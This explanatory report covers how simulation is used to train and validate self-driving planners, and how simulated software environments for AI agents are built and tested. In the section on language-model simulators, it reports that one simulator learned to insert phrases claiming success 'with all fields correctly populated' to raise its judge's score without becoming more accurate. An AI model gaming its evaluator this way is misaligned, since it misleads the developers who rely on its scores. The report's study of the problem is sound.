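2. It sends the car along a different path for a few seconds, chosen from 16,384 typical human movements. The car ends up as much as 20 metres ahead of or behind its recorded position, or 2 metres to the side, and turned by no more than 20 degrees. Other vehicles react according to the Intelligent Driver Model.
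3. From this new position, a *pseudo-expert* supplies the path the car should take next.
4. It discards unsafe or illegal results and renders the camera images for the rest.

No human drove from these new positions, so the researchers compared two substitutes for a human driver. The *recovery expert* searches about 103,000 recorded human paths for one that would bring the car back to where the recorded driver ended up. It produced 147,000 usable scenes. The *planner expert* is a rule-based program that is given every vehicle's exact position and does not have to return to the recorded path. It produced 237,000 usable scenes.

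Each planner trained on a random mixture of real and simulated scenes. The researchers kept the real set fixed while adding more simulated scenes. DiffusionDrive and a planner called LTF learned to copy the expert paths. GTRS-Dense, which rates a large set of possible paths, could also learn from simulated scenes that had only the simulator's scores and no expert path.

The table gives the best results on two test sets, navhard and navtest. The score, out of 100, combines penalties for collisions and traffic offences with measures such as progress and comfort.

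| Planner | navhard, real data only | navhard, with simulation | navtest, real data only | navtest, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 32.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller image network | 38.3 | 46.9 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger image network | 41.9 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The planner expert usually helped more than the recovery expert, whose paths became repetitive as the data grew. A planner's design also affected how much simulated data it could use. LTF, which predicts a single path, began to perform worse once simulated scenes outnumbered real ones. The researchers think this happened because the training data included several good answers to similar situations. DiffusionDrive, which can represent several possible paths, kept improving.

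Simulated scenes were more useful when the other vehicles reacted. The smaller GTRS-Dense scored 44.4 on navhard with 120,000 reactive scenes, compared with 43.7 with 141,000 non-reactive ones. Learning from scores alone worked only alongside human examples. Training the same planner on real scenes with scores but no human paths lowered its result from 38.3 to 37.6.

Neither test set involves a deployed car. Navtest has 12,146 recorded scenes, and Navhard combines 244 difficult recorded scenes with 4,164 synthetic ones. The synthetic scenes were made with Gaussian splatting, as was the added training data, and this similarity may explain part of the gain. DiffusionDrive improved by 6.3 points on the synthetic scenes but by only 0.8 on the recorded ones, although the smaller GTRS-Dense gained 5.3 points even on the recorded scenes. GTRS-Dense also learned from largely the same scores that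 the tests use.

The average score also doesn't reflect a loss of comfort. On the synthetic scenes, one of DiffusionDrive's two comfort scores fell from 72.8 to 31.9. The researchers attribute this drop partly to the rule-based expert the model was copying.

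## What simulated driving can show about safety

A planner that scores well in simulation may still be too dangerous to use without a human driver. Whether it is safe enough depends mainly on how often it would seriously hurt someone, and serious crashes are so rare that measuring their frequency through test driving takes a very long time. A simulator can produce dangerous situations on demand, but drawing conclusions about real roads from its results requires further assumptions.

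### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Let *p* be the probability that a car fails in any one mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record of that length, a developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up, and statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After 1,000 miles without a failure, the car might still fail as often as three times per 1,000 miles.

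*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

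Measuring the death rate takes more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and record about 96 deaths, to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%. Injuries are more common, so testing their rate takes fewer miles. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is below the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, although another driver is likely to hit even a very good car over that distance.

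Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million. But Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. RAND's figure also applies only if nobody dies and the car stays the same throughout, whereas Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware.

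A new version would have to start from zero miles unless the developer could show that it drives at least as well as the old one. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March (Quartz, 2026) and was adding roughly 50 million a quarter. At that pace, one version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes from such numbers that it may be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many of them are on the roads.

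### Making rare events common

Developers can avoid driving most of those miles by testing only the situations where something might go wrong. Waymo built a library of more than 40,000 such scenarios at Castle, a former air force base in California that it uses as a test track. Some come from national crash databases or from incidents that its test drivers saw. Employees invented others, such as a person stepping out of a portable toilet into the street. After running a scenario on the track, engineers can create hundreds of variations in simulation, and the Waymo World Model can now generate scenes that no car has recorded.

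A library contains only what somebody thought of or recorded. Developers can look for other failures by describing a general type of situation and letting a program search for its dangerous versions. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for a car turning right as a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. They varied three quantities:

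- how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds)
- how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres)
- how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds)

The program drew three values at random, ran the car's software in a simulator and recorded how close the car came to the pedestrian. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of the 1,294 runs were unsafe. No simple rule linked the three values to danger, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed the unsafe combinations.

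The 2% does not estimate how often the car would endanger pedestrians on the road, because the researchers made every value in their chosen ranges equally likely, and real pedestrians rarely stop for three seconds in front of a turning car. A search can show that a failure exists and help engineers fix it, but estimating how often the failure would happen on the road requires knowing how often the situation arises.

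Waymo tries to build these frequencies into the simulation. Its SimulationCity system, described in Waymo's *Simulation City*, generates whole trips, such as a 20-minute taxi ride across San Francisco or an 11-hour lorry journey from Phoenix to Dallas. The system draws other road users' behaviour from statistical distributions based on Waymo's own driving, government crash data and studies of ordinary drivers. For example, a simulated tailgater usually brakes in time but is occasionally distracted and does not. Waymo says that as it simulates more variations, the spread of outcomes converges on what it observes in reality. The announcement gives no figures for how close the match is, and there are few real cases of rare outcomes to compare with the simulation.

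Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results show how the software would handle human mistakes, but they provide little evidence about crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample included none.

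### Correcting for the exaggeration

A test that makes dangerous situations common will overstate the crash rate, but a developer who knows how much more common they became can correct for this. The method is *importance sampling*. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular trip *x* in ordinary traffic, and q(x) its probability in the test. Let I(x) be 1 if the car crashes on that trip and 0 if it doesn't. After *n* simulated trips, the estimated crash rate in ordinary traffic is

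r = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 10% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per 100,000 trips. A developer who simulates 10,000 ordinary trips will probably see no crashes. If half of the simulated trips include a cut-in instead, the developer will see about 500 crashes. Each crash is weighted by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, because the test made cut-ins 5,000 times as common. The estimated crash rate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again one per 100,000. The estimate has a standard error of about 4%, and reaching the same precision with ordinary trips would take about 53 million trips.

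The result depends on P, which cannot be checked in the simulator. If drivers cut in on one trip in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times as high as the estimate. Running more simulated trips would narrow the error bars but would not correct the estimate. The 10% also has to be right, and that depends on how realistic the simulated sensors, vehicle and traffic are. The estimate leaves out the risk from any situation that nobody included in the simulator, however dangerous it is.

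On a long trip, other drivers make hundreds of choices, and the weight P/q is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the test changes the probabilities of many choices, the weights can vary so widely that a few crashes with very large weights mostly determine the estimate.

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by changing very few of the surrounding cars' choices. Those cars drove normally almost all the time, and a neural network chose which one should make a dangerous move and when. The network's training reward penalised crashes with large weights, because large weights make the estimate unreliable. Like Gigaflow's developers, the researchers discarded uneventful moments during training. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of time steps, and training failed when they were kept.

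One study tested a simulated driving system on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. In ordinary simulated traffic, the system crashed about once in 6.3 million tests. With the trained traffic, it crashed about once in 311 tests, and the weighted crash rate matched the rate in ordinary traffic within the precision of the experiment. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 tests on average with the trained traffic, instead of 190 million. At a simulated roundabout, the trained traffic also reduced the number of tests needed more than 2,000-fold.

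The method can fail without obvious signs. When Feng, Sun and colleagues collected training data with the network's current policy instead of a fixed one, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They could detect this because they had run 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. The simulated traffic was a model built from recordings of human driving. Where the method's estimate did match the result of the ordinary tests, the match shows that the method reproduced the model's crash rate, but a wrong frequency in the model would affect both numbers.

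### The same tests in simulation and in reality

Researchers can check a simulator's result for a particular situation by staging that situation physically. Fremont and colleagues repeated seven of their simulated pedestrian cases at GoMentum Station, a test site in California that they had scanned to build the simulated streets. The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, as in the simulation. A motorised platform pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up and calibrate the equipment, and about 25 runs took another half-day.

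Two of the seven cases had been unsafe in simulation. Five of their eight runs on the track were also unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. The other five cases had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 runs on the track were safe. A simulated failure was therefore a useful guide to where the real car might fail. A simulated pass is harder to interpret because, with one unsafe run in 15, the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, even if all the runs were independent.

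In the one unsafe run on the track, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian. In simulation it had stayed 5.85 metres away, farther than in one of the two cases that the researchers considered safest. They had classed the case as marginal because slightly different timings produced failures in simulation. Here those failures were a better warning than the simulated distance.

Identical instructions also produced very different runs on the track. In one case, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove that error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again with the actual timings. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point, on a measure that combines errors in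 place and time. The team concluded that the simulator was good enough to find relevant tests, but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

The collision happened after the car's software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The researchers think the planner was at fault in four of the other five unsafe runs, mostly because it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first.

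*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* examines where such differences come from, using a small model car on indoor tracks. The researchers tested two driving systems. One steered directly from camera images, and the other used lidar to find obstacles and then planned a path round them. They ran each system in four ways:

- In a *software-only* test, both the car and its surroundings were simulated.
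- In a *vehicle-in-the-loop* test, the real car moved around the room but received simulated sensor data for its current position.
- In a *mixed-reality* test, the real car received real sensor data with simulated objects added.
- In a real test, nothing was simulated.

The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and course | Real | Software-only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed-reality |
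|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

The software-only tests were wrong in both directions, so a developer could not have corrected them by assuming that the simulator was always too harsh or always too lenient. On the hard course, they raised a false alarm about the camera system and gave false confidence in the lidar system. In the unfamiliar room, they gave false confidence in the camera system, probably because the simulated background did not reproduce the change of surroundings that disrupted the system in reality.

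Using a real car fixed most of the errors in movement. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car had travelled 30% further than the real one, but this difference almost vanished in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests. The camera system still failed all five runs on the hard course, so the simulated images were the more likely cause of its failures. For the lidar system, the researchers tested the cause by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then succeeded in all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The real failures had come from poor obstacle detection, because the simulated lidar had made obstacles easier to detect than they were in reality.

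The mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as the real-world tests in every row, and the lidar system hit obstacles in the same places. But each mixed-reality test needs a real car and runs in real time, so the method is better suited to checking selected cases than to searching through millions. The samples are very small, and the researchers say their simple simulator, which was not fully photorealistic, may have made the gap larger. They expect industrial simulators and full-size cars to have similar problems, but to a different degree.

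### What regulators ask of a simulator

A regulator has to decide whether to accept simulated results from a company seeking approval for its own car. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require the manufacturer to present a *safety case* rather than reach a single safety score. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

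The technical regulation requires evidence from virtual tests, track tests and driving on real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, and must monitor and report on their cars after release. They may use simulators that meet what UN News (2026) calls "strict credibility criteria".

Under the European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer has to establish the credibility of its simulation tools by showing what they can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what training their users need, and whether they suit the particular assessment. Under the last requirement, Fremont and colleagues' simulator would be acceptable for choosing which pedestrian tests to run on a track, but not for proving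 that the car keeps a certain distance from pedestrians.

Comparing a simulator with track tests mainly checks how the car behaves once a situation has begun. It cannot show how often drivers cut in or pedestrians hesitate. A simulator could reproduce every track test perfectly and still give the wrong crash rate if the frequencies set in it were wrong. Those frequencies have to come from real traffic, and they can change after a car is approved, which is one argument for requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars.

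### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the longest detailed public record of driverless operation among the companies discussed here. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the parts of five US metropolitan areas where it operates.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
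| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures cover 271.3 million miles and count crashes regardless of fault. They amount to about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and it supersedes the 2023 view of Feng, Sun and colleagues that driverless cars were still much less safe than people. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

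Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the government, and other researchers can download the data. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI independently reached similar conclusions about an earlier version of the figures. Some choices in the comparison could still change the size of the gap. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32% of injuries that are not reported to police. It adjusts for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the record shows an improvement on current traffic but not how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

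The record excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles for a comparison. It also omits dangerous or illegal driving that did not cause a crash.

Waymo uses these statistics to check its methods after release. Before releasing new software, it evaluates the software against set criteria using several methods, including simulation, and explains in a safety case why it considers the software safe enough. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls large-scale closed-loop simulation critical for finding rare dangers, but says that nothing can replace miles without a human driver. It warns that simulations, and people supervising a car, may "smooth over" unfamiliar situations without anyone noticing.

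### Faults that appeared after release

Several recalls in 2025 and 2026 involved driving that was largely absent from the crash statistics. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because some had driven past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. The incidents happened in April and May in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

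The problem persisted into November. After a series of incidents in active construction zones, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. A day later, it was still working on a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

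A second recall filed that day concerned police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Both events are ordinary, but a test of either one alone would not have included the combination. Waymo had finished updating its software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

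The school-bus recall reveals more about validation because Waymo had to show that a repair worked. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. NPR reports that NHTSA thought there had probably been earlier cases, given how many miles the fleet had driven.

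Waymo designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. A car could stop correctly for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road, even though staying stopped was more important. A car that passed a bus had therefore not necessarily failed to see it. The fault affected software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version on 5 November.

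Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November and filed the recall in December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate) covering 2,895 vehicles. The regulator said it opened the query because most of the reported incidents had happened after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

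None of these accounts attributes the faults to simulation or explains what Waymo had simulated beforehand. The faults are evidence against the whole release process, which also includes track tests, road driving and expert judgement. Waymo used this process to approve software that drove past stopped school buses, and then a repair that did not fully fix the problem. A low crash rate could not have shown whether the repair worked, because crash statistics do not include cars that pass a stopped bus without hitting anyone.

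By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation to establish that a car with such a repair wrongly passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000. Simulation could supply that many quickly, but they would be evidence of that rate only if situations in which the software classifies the car as blocking the bus came up about as often as they do on real roads.

The incidents after the update do not show that the cars became worse. The affected software was in use for about three months before the remedy, while the period since then covers almost a year, with the fleet driving more miles and schools watching more closely. Comparing rates would require the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and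 has received no citations since March 2026. A citation depends on somebody recording and reporting the violation, so eight months without one is encouraging but weaker evidence than a count of every bus the cars encountered.

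## Building simulated software environments

A driving simulator can only approximate the cameras, drivers and tyres on a street where a school bus has stopped. A software agent's environment is itself software, so a developer who has the program and its data can often copy it exactly. The agent may click through web pages, type commands into a terminal or call tools directly. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai et al., 2025) treats every tool call as a read or a write on a database. Looking up an order is a read, and registering a refund is a write.

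If the copy runs the same code on the same data as the real software, the same call makes the same change in both. The per-step error *e* in the simulation lemma is then zero, and so is the bound on the difference in returns, however long the agent works. But the lemma covers only errors in the transitions. An agent tested in an exact copy of a shop's program can still perform differently in the real shop if the test orders, customers or connected services differ from the real ones.

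### Running the real program

A *container* is an isolated package with a program, its files and its settings, which a computer can start and delete without affecting anything else. Suppose a shop wants to test its own agent on a customer who wants her $54.04 back for a water bottle. With the real program, the test runs as follows:

1. The developer saves an image of the shop's order software, together with a database of invented customers and orders.
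2. A container starts from that image, with no connection to the live shop.
3. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund function. The shop's own code checks that the order has arrived and has no earlier return, then writes the refund to the database.
4. A script compares the database with the expected result, and the developer deletes the container.

The agent encounters every quirk of the real code, including its error messages. But in step 3, the live software would send a request to a payment company to send the money, and the shop cannot run that company's system in a container. The developer has to write a stand-in that either always replies "accepted" or sometimes refuses.

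This method requires a program that the developer owns or can download. The 812 web tasks in WebArena, described in *WebForge* (2026), run on self-hosted web applications, including GitLab, a program for managing shared code. Developers outside Amazon cannot host Amazon's shop this way.

### Rebuilding the program

Developers who lack the original can write a replica with its own database. τ-bench's shop is a small one, written by people. Language models can now write replicas in bulk, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, used GPT-5 to produce 1,000 of them:

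1. The model receives a short description, such as an online shopping platform, and writes ten tasks that users might want done.
2. It designs the database tables that those tasks need.
3. It fills the tables with sample records, so that every task is possible from the start.
4. It lists the tools an agent would need and writes the code for each one. The code reads or writes the database.
5. It writes checks that compare the database before and after the agent's work.

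If code fails to run, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again up to five times. The process costs about $57 per 100 environments. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code but only 129 database records, so agents get little practice at finding one order among thousands.

In such a replica, the refund function is based on the model's assumptions about how shops work. If the model left out the rule that the shop allows only one return per order, the function will accept a second return every time. Errors like this are common. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of 100 sampled environments and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them in 83%, but they judged that the bugs blocked only 14% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively. The researchers inspected the bugs by hand and traced 44% to unusual inputs that the code did not handle, such as a missing value.

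Replicas can also be based on real tools. Fang and colleagues collected more than 30,000 tool descriptions, grouped them into over 1,000 domains, and generated a database structure and code for each. They manually inspected the domains that overlapped with τ-bench's and found that their versions closely matched the official ones. This is encouraging but limited evidence of realism, because τ-bench itself simulates a simplified shop.

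Replicas of websites also have to reproduce what the agent sees. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes copies of 153 real sites. A coding agent explores each site in a browser, rebuilds its pages on a small database, then attempts a list of tasks and adds any missing pages or functions. Volunteers compare the result with the original, usually in two or three rounds of one to two hours each. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 of the automatically built copies had faults in their images or appearance, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing.

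### Letting a language model invent the replies

The quickest way to build a simulated software environment is to use a language model instead of a program. The model reads a description of the tools, the starting situation and the history so far, then writes what the tool would have returned. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this *neural synthesis*. Simia uses the method for training, and OpenAI uses a simulator of this kind for testing before release.

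When the agent calls the refund function, the model simulating that function might write that the return is registered and $54.04 will go back to the customer's credit card. The reply looks right, but there is no order to change, and the refund is recorded only in the text of the conversation.

Suppose the agent cancels a different order in step 2 and asks for a list of the customer's open orders in step 6. If the simulator uses a database, the cancellation changes one field to "cancelled", and the query in step 6 reads that field. If a language model simulates the environment, it has to write the whole list again. It may copy the orders from the starting description without removing the cancelled one, so that the order reappears as open. An agent that then cancels it again has responded sensibly to an impossible situation. A buggy database can also give a wrong answer, but it will usually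 give the same one each time.

Developers accept this risk because simulators let them create environments they could not otherwise build. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), mentions systems with irreversible operations and private systems that outsiders cannot copy. Developers can also use a written instruction to make the simulator produce a fault on demand. In one of the paper's examples, the simulated computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, so a program finishes downloading but fails to install. A refund simulator could make the payment service stop responding just after it has sent the money.

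The team trained two simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other tools. To compare simulated replies with real ones, they had another language model score each reply on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency, and converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100. Their larger simulator had the highest overall score, 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. The simulator scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on web search, where a good reply requires knowing what is on the web.

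Such scores depend on the judge. During training, the simulator learned to add phrases saying an operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making its replies more accurate. The team partly countered this by checking some replies with code.

Developers can also combine code with a language model. In *CompoWorld* (2026), most tools run as tested code, and the model simulates only the 7.1% that the researchers could not reproduce locally.

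### Checking the replies against real code

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) do without a judge in *EnvSimBench*. They let an agent use tools in small code-driven environments while a program recorded the data before and after every call. From these recordings they chose 400 calls in 167 environments. The model under test receives the complete data from before the call, the call and the tool's code, and returns a reply and a list of changes to the data. A program applies those changes and compares the result with what the real code produced. The model fails if any field is wrong.

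The table gives the percentage of calls whose resulting data were exactly right. The models' reasoning was switched off for every column except the last, which repeats the test with it on.

| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | Any change | Any change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 46 | 17 | 24 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
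| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 48 | 17.5 | 18 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 40 | 12 | 16 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 50 | 16 | 22 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 44 | 14 | 28 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

The models were almost always right about calls that should change nothing, but none got more than 4% right when a call should make exactly five changes. Scores partly recovered at seven or more changes because many of those calls repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

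A refund typically changes the order's status, the amount owed, the payment history and perhaps a log. The closest case in the benchmark is a call that registers returned equipment, which should update four fields and create a log entry. All the models whose answers Liu and colleagues describe got it wrong, mostly by leaving out the log entry. GPT-5.4 updated all four fields correctly but gave the new log entry the wrong identifier.

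Some of these failures are unavoidable. A call that verifies a one-time password stores the current time, which no model can predict from the code. Qwen3.5 found all five fields that should change but got the time wrong by 34 seconds, so it failed. But such values occur in only 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they cannot explain most of those failures.

Other errors contradict information in the prompt. In one case, the data showed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete it on the grounds that it was "already completed". In another, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and three models rejected them for having invalid latitudes, one of which was 38.75 degrees, although nothing in the code would have rejected them.

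The agent often has no way to notice these failures. For four of the seven models, the reply matched the real one word for word in at least half of the failures with three or more changes. The customer's refund would appear to have gone through even though the simulated accounts were wrong.

The test is easier than real use in one respect, because the simulator gets the full, correct data before every call. In a long conversation, it would have to work from its own earlier replies. Qwen3.5 was right on 64% of calls with a single change, so if errors were independent, it would get three such calls in a row right only about 26% of the time. But exact matching is strict, and some of the errors would never affect an agent's task. All seven models predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so newer simulators may do better.

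Code-driven environments also gave better results than environments simulated by GPT-5 when Wang, Xu and colleagues trained agents in each with the same tasks and tools. On a test of calling functions correctly, an agent with eight billion parameters scored 53.8 before training, 52.5 after training in the GPT-5 simulation, and 65.9 after training in the code-driven environment. For a larger agent, the two methods differed by only 2.5 points.

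### Resets, speed and cost

| | Driving simulator | Container or replica | Language-model simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Load a starting scene | Restore the saved database | Start a new conversation |
| Speed | Centuries of driving a day with simple shapes, but slow with generated video | About as fast as the real program | One model response for every tool call |
| Cost | Very low with simple shapes, high with realistic sensors | Mostly in building it | Little to build, but a charge for every reply |
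| Reversibility | Complete inside the simulator | Complete inside the container | Nothing real changes, but the model may lose track of simulated changes |

Simulation saves less time for software agents than for self-driving cars, because an online shop's software already responds in a fraction of a second. *WebHarbor*'s replicas take an average of 7.4 seconds to start and 6.7 seconds to reset. Developers gain speed mainly by running many copies at once. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran 1,024 copies at every training step.

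Containers also let developers undo an agent's changes to the real program. A developer can let an agent delete every order in the shop's database, then restore the orders a moment later, whereas a real car that hits something on a test track needs repairs.

### What a copy leaves out

An agent that handles the refund perfectly in a container may still fail in the live shop, even though the refund code is identical. The first obstacle may be logging in. Wang, Xu and colleagues assumed in all their tasks that the user had already logged in. *WebHarbor* measured the effect of this assumption by turning off automatic login in WebArena and giving four small agents the password instead. Their success rates fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, from between 17% and 29%. A live shop may also have limits that remain after login, such as requiring a manager's approval for large refunds.

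If a connection fails after a shop registers a refund but before its reply arrives, an agent that tries again could pay the customer twice. An agent trained where every call succeeds has never needed to check whether the first attempt went through. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added common network, server and website failures to three existing benchmarks, and success rates dropped significantly. Adding faults resembles domain randomization in driving, and it likewise prepares an agent only for the kinds of fault that somebody included.

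In the live shop, other people act while the agent is working. Between the agent's lookup and its refund, a human colleague may refund the same order, or the customer may cancel her request on the website. Like a driving simulator without traffic, a container with only the agent in it lacks these other participants, even if it copies the shop's code exactly.

A replica of a website also becomes outdated as the original changes. *WebForge* cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of tasks on live websites had expired within a year. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that in 13 of 100 live tasks, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition. *WebFactory* (2026) reports checking every live task by hand within 24 hours before testing, since products sell out and layouts change. Developers usually cite such figures as a reason to avoid live sites, but the figures also show how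 quickly a replica stops resembling its original. *TimeWarp* (2026) runs versions of the same sites from different periods in containers, so developers can test an agent on a redesign without waiting years for one.

Finally, nothing in the container reaches the outside world, so the agent sends no real payments or emails, and no customer reports a problem later. A database check can confirm that the agent entered the right refund, but it can't confirm that the money would reach the customer, whose account might be closed.

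### The same websites, copied and live

*WebHarbor* compares four agents on the live websites used in WebVoyager, an older benchmark, and on replicas of those sites. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | +10.2 |

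All four models did better on the replicas and kept the same ranking, but the gaps between them changed. Qwen3-VL-235B led GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites but by only 1.7 on the replicas, so a developer using the replicas might have chosen between them on price.

The team attributes the higher scores to fewer outdated tasks and access problems. Website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated, and bot defences blocked about 38% of tasks on another live benchmark. Some of the difference may therefore reflect broken tests instead of weaker agents, though an agent that a website blocks has still failed the shopper using it.

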